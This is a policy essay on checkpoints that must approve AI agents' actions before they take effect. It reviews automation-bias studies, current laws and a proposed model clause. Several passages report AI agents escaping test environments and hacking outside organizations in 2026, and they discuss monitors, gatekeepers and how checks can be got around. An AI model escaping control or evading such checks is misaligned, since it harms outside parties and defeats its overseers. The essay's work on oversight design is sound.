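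A person's errors are no longer independent of a program's if the program suggests the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Real systems may be wrong less often, which could make people even less watchful.

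Reviewers who all look at the same text can also miss the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. The same command text removes only temporary files in one project but destroys the source code in another.

Caper's developers tested it and several other checks on 682 coding tasks. With no check, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With each of five checks that read only text, including a rule-based one and auto mode, the figure was between 14.8% and 18.8%. The developers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so this doesn't measure Anthropic's version. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows an AI reviewer what changed. It reduced the figure to 6.7%.

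On another set of tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the same reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless versions without this evidence and 1% with it. New evidence therefore seems to help more than another opinion on the same text. But Caper can't take back a message once it has left the isolated copy, and nobody can try out a real refund this way.

### Leaving a few decisions to people

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but by the three-hundredth they may approve a malicious action out of habit. Requiring approval more often can therefore make a checkpoint less safe. The paper supports this with modelling, not a study of real reviewers, but Anthropic's trial suggests the same.

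*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement that saves a person's attention for the cases that need it. Rules first block actions that are never acceptable, then other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The arrangement can also include an AI reviewer between the rules and the person.

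Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large shop's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Fixed rules allow 8,500, such as order lookups and refunds under $100 for returned goods. They refuse 300, such as refunds to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. An AI reviewer checks the remaining 1,200, approves 1,150 and refers 50 to an employee.

| Stage | Actions settled | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through |
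|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8,800 | 8 | 2 |
| AI reviewer | 1,150 | 0 | 2 |
| Employee | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 14 | 6 |

Reviewing the 50 referred cases at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. Reviewing all 10,000 actions this way would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 full-time employees. Referral also makes refusing a normal part of the employee's day, because about one in six of the referred actions is harmful, compared with one in 500 overall.

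The arrangement still depends on how well the employee decides. If the employee approved 46% of the harmful actions, as Yan's participants did after the AI screening, the system would stop about 12 of the 20. If they caught as small a share as Anthropic's testers did, it would stop nine. If the system automatically refused all 50, it would stop 16 of the 20 but block 42 legitimate actions. The employee is therefore worth having only if they can approve most of those 42 without approving many of the eight harmful actions among the 50.

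For that, the employee needs to see the customer's request, the exact action, the relevant earlier steps and the likely result, with links to the underlying records because a polished summary can mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were good at finding the defects in a task.

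It would also make sense to hide the AI reviewer's recommendation until the employee has made a first decision, given what happened to the radiologists. Refusing should be as easy as approving, and a request that nobody answers in time should be refused automatically. If managers judge employees by how many requests they clear, employees will soon stop taking the extra time.

The choice of which cases to refer to people matters as much as the number referred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring cases to people when the program lacks the evidence to decide, and stating what is missing. The lost parcel is such a case, because the employee can find information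 the program lacks.

The shop shouldn't leave each employee to set these tiers. When Yan let a third group write standing rules for four kinds of action, its members chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, so asking employees whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal the problem.

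A better test, which Anthropic uses, is to occasionally insert a harmful request that can't take effect. If the employee approves it, the shop learns that the review isn't working before a real harmful request gets through. The shop should also have someone check a random sample of the actions that the rules and the AI reviewer cleared, since the employee never sees the four harmful ones among them.

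## Which AI rules already require a checkpoint?

Many AI laws call for human oversight, but only a few require it before an action takes effect. One test is whether a firm that skipped the check would break the law even if the action did no harm. The table sorts the main rules by this test.

| Rule | What has to wait | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric match, until two people confirm it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
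| California SB 1120 | Refusing medical care as unnecessary, until a clinician decides | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Firing or disciplining an employee mainly on a program's output, until a person corroborates it | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rest of Article 14 | Nothing, but people must be able to oversee the system and stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
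| California SB 53 | No individual action, but developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No individual action, but developers have similar duties to publish and report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nothing by law, though it recommends human approval at significant points | Voluntary |
| US guidance on banks' models | Nothing, and it leaves agents out | Issued in April 2026 |

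The three checkpoint rules at the top cover an AI agent that does one of the listed things, just as they cover any other software. None of them deals specifically with AI agents.

### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is the clearest case of an AI rule that already requires a checkpoint. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognizes people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the software only confirms that you are who you claim to be. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the system's safeguards to ensure that "no action or decision is taken" on the basis of a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

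Suppose national law lets a football club use face recognition to keep banned fans out of its stadium. The software matches a man at the gate with a photograph on the club's list. The steward can't turn him away on that basis until two trained employees have separately compared the images and confirmed the match. If they disagree, or one of them is unavailable, the man gets in. The checkpoint still fails closed, because the action it controls is turning him away, and that action is blocked.

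According to the Act's introduction, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person. The extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the two people may work for the same organization and one of them may be the system's operator, so the employee who sees the alert needs only one colleague to confirm the match. They will probably make some of the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same two pictures. Another article requires the system's log to identify the people who verified each match, which would help an inspector see whether the club had skipped the second check.

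The rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. Those are the settings where a false match can do the most damage, such as a wrongful arrest. The exception applies only after a legislature has decided that requiring two people is disproportionate.

The Act has a different checkpoint for police who want to use AI to identify people in public places in real time. They need authorization from a court or an independent authority before each use, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. This rule has applied since February 2025.

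Article 14 does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

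### A duty to make oversight possible

The rest of Article 14 covers every system the Act classes as high-risk, such as those firms use to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

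Article 14 can make AI systems safer, but it does not require anyone to check a decision before it takes effect. Under Article 14, an employer could let a recruitment system reject 1,000 applicants overnight without anyone reading an application first, as long as a recruiter could understand the rejections and reverse them.

EU data protection law comes somewhat closer to a checkpoint, since it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. But it has exceptions, such as explicit consent, and when one applies, the person may have only a right to ask for human review after the decision.

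Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. A developer might therefore conclude that a very autonomous system needs a person's approval before certain actions, and build in a checkpoint. Article 14 leaves that judgement to the developer, though a regulator could dispute it.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be or exactly how to do the job. The complaint is partly fair. The Act describes what overseers must be able to do, but a company could meet much of that description on paper by giving one employee a stop button and hundreds of decisions an hour to review. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Even a rule like Article 14(5) is open to this problem, because a log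 of the two people who confirmed a match can't show whether they asked a chatbot.

Most AI agents fall outside Article 14 because their tasks are not on the high-risk list. An online shop's refund agent, for example, would not normally qualify. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The EU has been able to enforce those rules on model developers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Those duties apply to the company that makes the model and don't require a checkpoint before the refund agent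 sends money.

### A clinician must refuse the treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before an expensive treatment, and many use software to process the requests. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, lets software approve a request but not deny, delay or change the treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision.

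Suppose a doctor requests an MRI for a patient with back pain. If the insurer's software finds that the request meets the criteria, it can approve the scan within seconds. Otherwise it has to pass the request to a clinician, who must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. An AI agent could collect the records and draft a refusal, but couldn't send it until the clinician had decided.

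Checking only the refusals makes good use of the clinician's time, because a wrong refusal can leave someone untreated. Wrong approvals mainly cost the insurer money, so it already has a strong incentive to prevent them.

However, the insurer's own clinician still makes the decision, and the insurer saves money when it refuses coverage. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor had signed off on every denial, so a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. SB 1120's list of what the clinician must consider is more useful, since nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But patients can't see how long the clinician spent on a refusal, so the rule depends on regulators to check.

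Other states have similar laws with different wording. Texas forbids firms that review treatment requests from letting an automated system make a denial, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. Nebraska's law is weaker. It only forbids making an algorithm the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer may be able to comply by having a clinician glance at the algorithm's recommendation and agree. These laws also don't cover many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

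### A person must corroborate the firing

California has also added a checkpoint for workplace decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, on 13 October 2025, sharing McNerney's concerns but calling the bill's rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). McNerney then introduced SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. His office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the country. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

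The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), divides decisions by how much the employer relies on an automated decision system (ADS). An ADS is software that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement about people. An employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" when disciplining or firing someone. An employer that relies primarily on one "shall direct a human to corroborate the decision". If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

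So, at least on paper, the decision can't take effect if the checkpoint is skipped. An AI agent that manages warehouse shifts could recommend dismissing a slow worker, but it couldn't lawfully dismiss the worker by itself. The employer must also give the worker a written notice that it relied primarily on an ADS and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice is useful because someone outside the company then knows there should have been a check.

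The release condition is fairly weak, though. The reviewer may use other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, but may also rely on the data that produced the output. Suppose the agent recommends firing the warehouse worker because a scanner recorded too few parcels. A manager can open the scanner's records, see the same low number and corroborate the decision. If the scanner was broken, the manager has confirmed that the agent read the records correctly but missed that the records were wrong. Requiring at least one piece of evidence from another source would catch this kind of error more often.

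An employer might also avoid the checkpoint by arguing that it relied on the software only a little. The law doesn't define "primarily", so a manager who adds a few sentences of opinion to an automated score could claim that the decision was based mainly on the opinion. But once somebody proves in a legal proceeding that the employer used an ADS for the decision, the employer has to show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives an honest employer a reason to keep good records, although the law doesn't specify which ones.

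The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose, for illustration, that the check takes an hour of a manager's time, which costs $60, and that the state discovers one violation in ten. An employer that skipped the check would then expect to pay $50 in civil penalties, less than the $60 it saved. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so the employer's total risk is larger. The penalty alone still seems low for a decision that takes away someone's job.

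Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the term for cutting a driver or courier off from an app. The final version covers employees and their discipline or termination, so it probably won't help most drivers whom the apps treat as independent contractors. Earlier versions would also have let workers sue for damages and demand a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and gives employees a description of the data instead of a copy. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The checkpoint doesn't cover hiring, pay or promotion.

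### Plans, reports and recommendations

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with far larger harms, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. They apply mainly to big developers of the most advanced models, who must publish frameworks explaining how they manage such risks. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

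An incident report comes too late to stop the incident, but two other requirements in SB 53 come closer to a checkpoint. First, a developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model. Like an export filing, this requires the developer to state certain facts at release, but no one else has to approve them. Second, the developer must follow its own framework. If it promises there not to release a model until the model passes a certain test, breaking that promise is unlawful. A developer can therefore bind itself to a checkpoint, but it can also leave one out or publish a revised framework with a weaker test. This is management-based regulation, with the firm choosing both the control points and the limits.

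Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which a government agency published in January 2026, addresses agents' actions more directly. It recommends that organizations decide at which significant points an agent must get a person's approval. Examples include high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data. This is the right kind of control for an agent, and far more specific than a general call for oversight. But the recommendation is not legally binding. Companies that follow it can also decide for themselves which points are significant, so one bank might require approval for every payment above $100 and another only for those above $100,000.

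### US bank guidance leaves agents out

The main US guidance on the models banks use does not require a checkpoint for AI agents, although banks are used to checkpoints. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. Banks should choose suitable controls for such systems under their own risk management practices.

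The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. So if a bank used a filter to block large payments by an AI agent, the guidance would cover neither the agent nor the filter.

Including agents would not have made the guidance a checkpoint rule, because it has no enforceable standards and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Under the guidance, validation, a test of whether a model works as expected, generally happens before the model's first use. But a bank with an urgent business need may use the model first, with extra controls, and validate it later. Even if the guidance were binding, this checkpoint could fail open, and it would check only the model, not the actions that follow.

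Regulators can still act against unsafe practices at banks, and an agent's payments and securities orders must pass the same legal checks as anyone else's. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed on 1 May that the guidance doesn't apply to generative or agentic AI, and expected other risk management practices to help banks adopt them, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC, one of the other two regulators, wrote in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the banking agencies.

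### The 2026 incidents and the official response

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached the internet and hacked outside organizations, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic then built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and automatically blocks any that look like an attempt to escape from or exploit the test environment. OpenAI promised more isolated environments and stricter requirements throughout a model's development. Anthropic's tool is a checkpoint, but the company built it voluntarily and could presumably switch it off.

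By late August, the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory step under the AI Act, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

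On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it very clearly doesn't. In comments quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat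 an agent as in service because it escaped during development, and said the Act's drafters had not envisaged the problem.

An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform with customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

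The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives some support to the Commission's reading. However, "testing" here seems to mean planned trials, such as trying out a hiring system with real applicants, and an escape is unplanned. Scannell's reading looks closer to the text, though it would leave a dangerous period in a model's development largely outside the Act.

If the Act applies only once the agent has escaped, as the official holds, it works much like liability. The risk of a fine gives a developer a reason to secure its tests, but the developer need not carry out any particular check before connecting an agent to the internet. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested a broader theory to Bloomberg, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would impose a duty before the escape, though Stanciuc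 doesn't report any argument that it would require a check on each action.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single, independent AI oversight body established by law. The International Bar Association links this recommendation to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, not to escaping agents.

US authorities have also relied on investigations after the event. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

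## What would a checkpoint rule for AI agents have to say?

Current laws require a check before a few kinds of decisions take effect, such as refusing a medical treatment, but they don't cover most of what an AI agent does. A broader rule would have to say which actions must wait, who checks them and what evidence is needed to approve them. So far, researchers and individuals have answered these questions in more detail than legislators have.

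### Proposals so far

The preprint *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases its proposal for AI agents on the way institutions deal with powerful people. Nobody supervises a doctor's thinking, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. Under the proposal, an agent would similarly be free to plan however it liked, but it couldn't carry out designated high-risk actions by itself.

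The agent would send its proposed action to a central hub. The hub would return a random identifier and a list of the evidence required, and the agent would collect a signed statement, or attestation, from each source. For example, before an agent could release new software to customers, the testing system would have to attest that the tests had passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system would have to attest that two people had approved the code, and a security scanner would have to attest that it had found no serious flaws. The hub would refuse the release if any attestation was missing, had expired, carried the wrong identifier or lacked a valid signature. The agent couldn't forge attestations because it wouldn't have the sources' signing keys.

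Requiring attestations from several sources suits agents well because the facts that make an action right or wrong are often missing from the tool call. But each extra source can also fail. If an action needs five attestations and each source is independently available 99% of the time, about 5% of legitimate requests will have to wait (1 − 0.99⁵).

Two individuals have submitted related ideas to international bodies. Anyone can make such a submission, and publication doesn't mean the body agrees with it. Erik P sent *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and attached an earlier submission to NIST. Erik P proposes the rule "no credential, no action". The credential would name the parties responsible for the agent and cover one particular combination of model, tools and settings, so changing any of these would invalidate it. *Computation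 Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in March 2027. It would hold each action until two separate components had approved it, the second at the point where the action takes effect.

Other proposals deal with many agents acting at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives the example of shopping agents that all switch to the same insurer when it cuts its price. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all leave. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the market action would slow this cycle and give people time to respond. Clearance periods would let a company cancel its agent's deal before it became final. The institute presents these as possible controls and makes no policy recommendations. A delay counts as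 a checkpoint only if someone can stop the action before it takes effect.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes automatic halts in a controlled market for agents, separate from the open internet. A halt could begin when transactions between agents suddenly multiplied or one group of agents took over a shared resource. The system would first slow down particular agents or charge them more for each transaction, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

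The bills in Congress would not require a check before each risky action. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write standards for identifying agents and for allowing, denying or revoking their actions. Federal agencies and contractors would have to include these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most advanced models keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the Homeland Security Department could order a developer to act. Such an order could stop a dangerous system, but probably only after its first dangerous action.

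AI companies have also proposed rules, but these cover the release of models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block one. Neither framework's tests would check whether an agent using an approved model was about to delete the wrong database.

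### A model clause

The clause below is an original illustration, not the text of any bill, and its thresholds are invented.

1. Effects covered. A request from an AI agent needs a check if it would move more than $10,000, permanently delete or alter records that more than 1,000 people rely on, or send messages to more than 1,000 people. Related requests within 24 hours count as one. A request counts as an agent's unless a person has authenticated that particular request.
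2. Gatekeeper. The business that operates the service where the effect would occur must run the check.
3. Release conditions. The gatekeeper must confirm whom the agent acts for, that this person or organization currently authorizes the action, and any other facts that the regulator requires for that type of action. The agent's own word is not enough.
4. Independence. The check must run outside the agent, and only the gatekeeper may change its settings.
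5. Hard blocks. No agent may override a refusal. A person may do so only with the gatekeeper's authority, and not for their own request.
6. Failure. If the gatekeeper cannot complete the check, the action must wait.
7. Emergencies. A named employee of the gatekeeper may release a single action without a completed check to prevent imminent harm to people or to an essential service, and must report it to the regulator within 72 hours.
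8. Records. The gatekeeper must record every request, decision, override and reason, and keep the records for five years.
9. Testing. Before first use, after each major change and at least once a year, the gatekeeper must test whether forbidden requests get through and search for routes around the check.
10. Certification. Each year a named senior officer must certify what the tests found and that the gatekeeper has fixed any failures.

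### Reasons for each element

The clause names effects rather than tools because a developer can easily rename or replace a tool. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves each organization to decide which of its actions are high-risk, but a law can't do that because a firm could escape it by designating none. Wu and colleagues also list deploying software, disclosing protected information and controlling physical devices among the actions that matter. The clause omits these because a simple number can't define them, though a legislature might want to add them later.

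The last sentence of element 1 deals with agents that pose as people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody can enforce a rule requiring agents to identify themselves, and that capable agents can increasingly solve CAPTCHAs. So the sentence requires people to authenticate large requests instead. Users can still get around this by giving an agent their password and codes.

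Das offers a useful test for choosing the gatekeeper, which is that the action must be technically impossible to complete without the gatekeeper's approval. A firewall or filter that checks requests doesn't qualify if the action can be completed without it. A bank passes the test for payments from accounts held there, but a model developer usually fails because the customer can switch to another model.

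The word "currently" in the release conditions matters because authority can change while an agent is working. In another of the Gradient Institute's examples, a company lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000 but lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The gatekeeper can also refer a decision to a person instead of immediately approving or refusing the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint that can do this for lawful but consequential actions, and that checks whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read.

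The check has to be independent so that a planted instruction can't reach it. *Mandato* (2026) adds that when developers put an agent's limits in the same code that carries out its actions, no outsider can verify that the limits applied.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) goes further and says that using a second language model as a safety filter is a severe weakness under the brokers' market access rule. That seems too strong, because the rule's exclusive control requirement is about who can change the check, and a broker can control a language model. Still, comparing an order with a limit takes no judgement about meaning, so there is no good reason to use a language model for it. The paper proposes mathematical proofs that each order stays within the limits, though these can't show that the limits are sensible.

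The rule should require hard blocks because a program can dismiss warnings very quickly. People disagree more about what should happen when the check fails. Das would never treat a timeout or a network failure as permission. Erik P would block payments and irreversible actions but let low-impact, reversible ones rely on a recent approval for a while. For machines, Erik P would disable dangerous movement and keep the monitoring on, since a sudden complete shutdown can itself cause an accident. The clause can be as strict as Das's rule because it covers neither machines nor minor actions.

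A strict default needs an emergency exception. Suppose a hospital's agent has to warn 3,000 patients about a contaminated medicine while the email provider's authorization system is down. The exception would let an employee of the provider release that one message, but would require the release to be reported. The reporting requirement should discourage staff from using the exception whenever the check is slow.

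Records should include refusals, because a sudden cluster of them may reveal that somebody has hijacked the agent. Erik P suggests testing the check by reusing an old approval, presenting a stolen token, changing the agent's configuration and disconnecting the service that confirms credentials. Those tests examine only requests that reach the check, so the clause also requires a search for routes around it. It requires the officer to certify the results because, as Knight Capital showed, an officer who certifies only a list of existing controls can overlook the danger of a missing one.

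### Four actions under the clause

| Action | Gatekeeper | How well the clause works |
|---|---|---|
| A $40,000 supplier payment | The company's bank | Well, if the evidence is independent of the agent |
| Deleting a production database | The cloud provider, or the company if it runs its own servers | Well for an outright deletion, poorly for damage through ordinary edits |
| Sending 5,000 emails | The email service | It limits unauthorized mailings but can't ensure that the messages are right |
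| Running code on the user's own machine | None | Not at all, until the code uses a covered service |

Suppose a manufacturer's agent receives a $40,000 invoice for steel. The company has told its bank that the agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000, and the regulator requires evidence of delivery. The bank compares the account number with the company's supplier list and gets a signed confirmation from the warehouse system. If a fraudster has emailed the agent new bank details, the account number won't match and the bank stops the payment. This check works only if the agent can't edit the supplier list.

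The clause is vague about how to combine related payments. A bank can easily add up four payments of $10,000 from one account. But if the agent splits the invoice among accounts at five banks, each bank gets a request for $8,000, which is below the threshold.

Suppose an agent authorized to delete old test databases mistakes the live customer database for one of them. The cloud provider can check whether other programs are still using the database, and the regulator could also require a recent backup that the agent can't reach. Somebody might still delete the backup just after the backup service confirms that it exists. Salfeld-Nebgen would make each attestation, such as the backup service's confirmation, expire quickly to reduce this risk, but accepts that doing so can't eliminate it.

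The agent could do the same damage by overwriting the records one at a time. The clause covers permanent alterations, but each edit would look like normal work to the provider. A clearance period would help more. If the provider had to keep recoverable copies for seven days, the company could reverse either kind of damage, though the copies would need some extra storage. A company that runs its own servers is its own gatekeeper, so its managers determine how independent the check is.

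The 5,000 emails need a check beforehand because, as Erik P notes, senders can rarely take an email back. The email service can count the recipients and confirm that the account's owner authorized a mailing of that size, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has attached the right bank statement to each message. It could send the first 50 and hold the rest for half an hour to give the sender time to notice a mistake.

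The word "related" is hard to apply. A support agent that answers 5,000 separate questions in a day probably shouldn't need approval for a mass mailing, but one that writes 5,000 versions of the same scam should need it. Delay can also do harm. If an airline's agent has to tell 5,000 passengers that their flight is cancelled, the emergency exception doesn't apply, because a missed flight isn't imminent harm to people in the usual sense. The airline would have to authorize such messages in advance.

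The clause fails in the fourth case. If an agent on someone's laptop writes a program that deletes ten years of family photos, no business operates the laptop, so nobody has to check the deletion. If the program asks a bank to send $40,000, the bank's check applies as usual. But if the program breaks into another company's server, the clause provides little protection, because the attack works by getting past the controls of the company that is supposed to do the checking. This gap is serious because the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did their damage by hacking.

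A legislature could require operating-system developers to check code before it runs on personal computers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CSAgent, which uses an operating-system service to apply rules that depend on the user's intent and the circumstances. But owners can replace a computer's operating system, and a compulsory check would give software companies some control over every program people run at home. It seems better to require developers to offer the check and let users decide whether to turn it on. That would prevent some accidents but wouldn't stop a user who wanted to do harm.

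### Objections and replies

Stock orders all have to reach an exchange or a similar trading system, but agents' actions have no such common destination. This is a weak objection to a checkpoint rule, because card payments go through thousands of banks and each can check its own customers. It is a much stronger objection to a halt across many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared services, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection for the interruption. A statute could provide that protection and make large operators agree on a joint procedure. On the open internet, though, there may be no operator between two agents to carry it out.

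Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a supervising company, so a checkpoint inside the model or at its developer would be easy to avoid. The clause instead puts the check at the bank or the cloud provider, where it applies whichever model the agent uses. Erik P's proposal also applies the same requirements to open and closed models. A check at the service doesn't prevent harm that needs no cooperating service, such as hacking.

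Cost and delay are harder to dismiss. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that proposed changes to its own strategy. When a person had to approve the changes, six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. Without that approval, similar changes took effect within about two minutes. People vetoed two proposals during that period, so the wait had some value. Six decisions are too few to generalize from, but a business that needs an answer at night can't always wait until morning. The clause therefore lets a program make the decision when the evidence is clear.

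Fixed costs are a particular problem for small gatekeepers. If a checking system costs $200,000 a year, a provider with 10 million covered requests pays 2 cents for each, while one with 10,000 pays $20. Shared software and public standards would narrow the gap but not close it. But leaving checks voluntary can put the firms that use them at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose business because their checks make them slower and more expensive. A compulsory check removes that disadvantage, at least among firms that obey the law.

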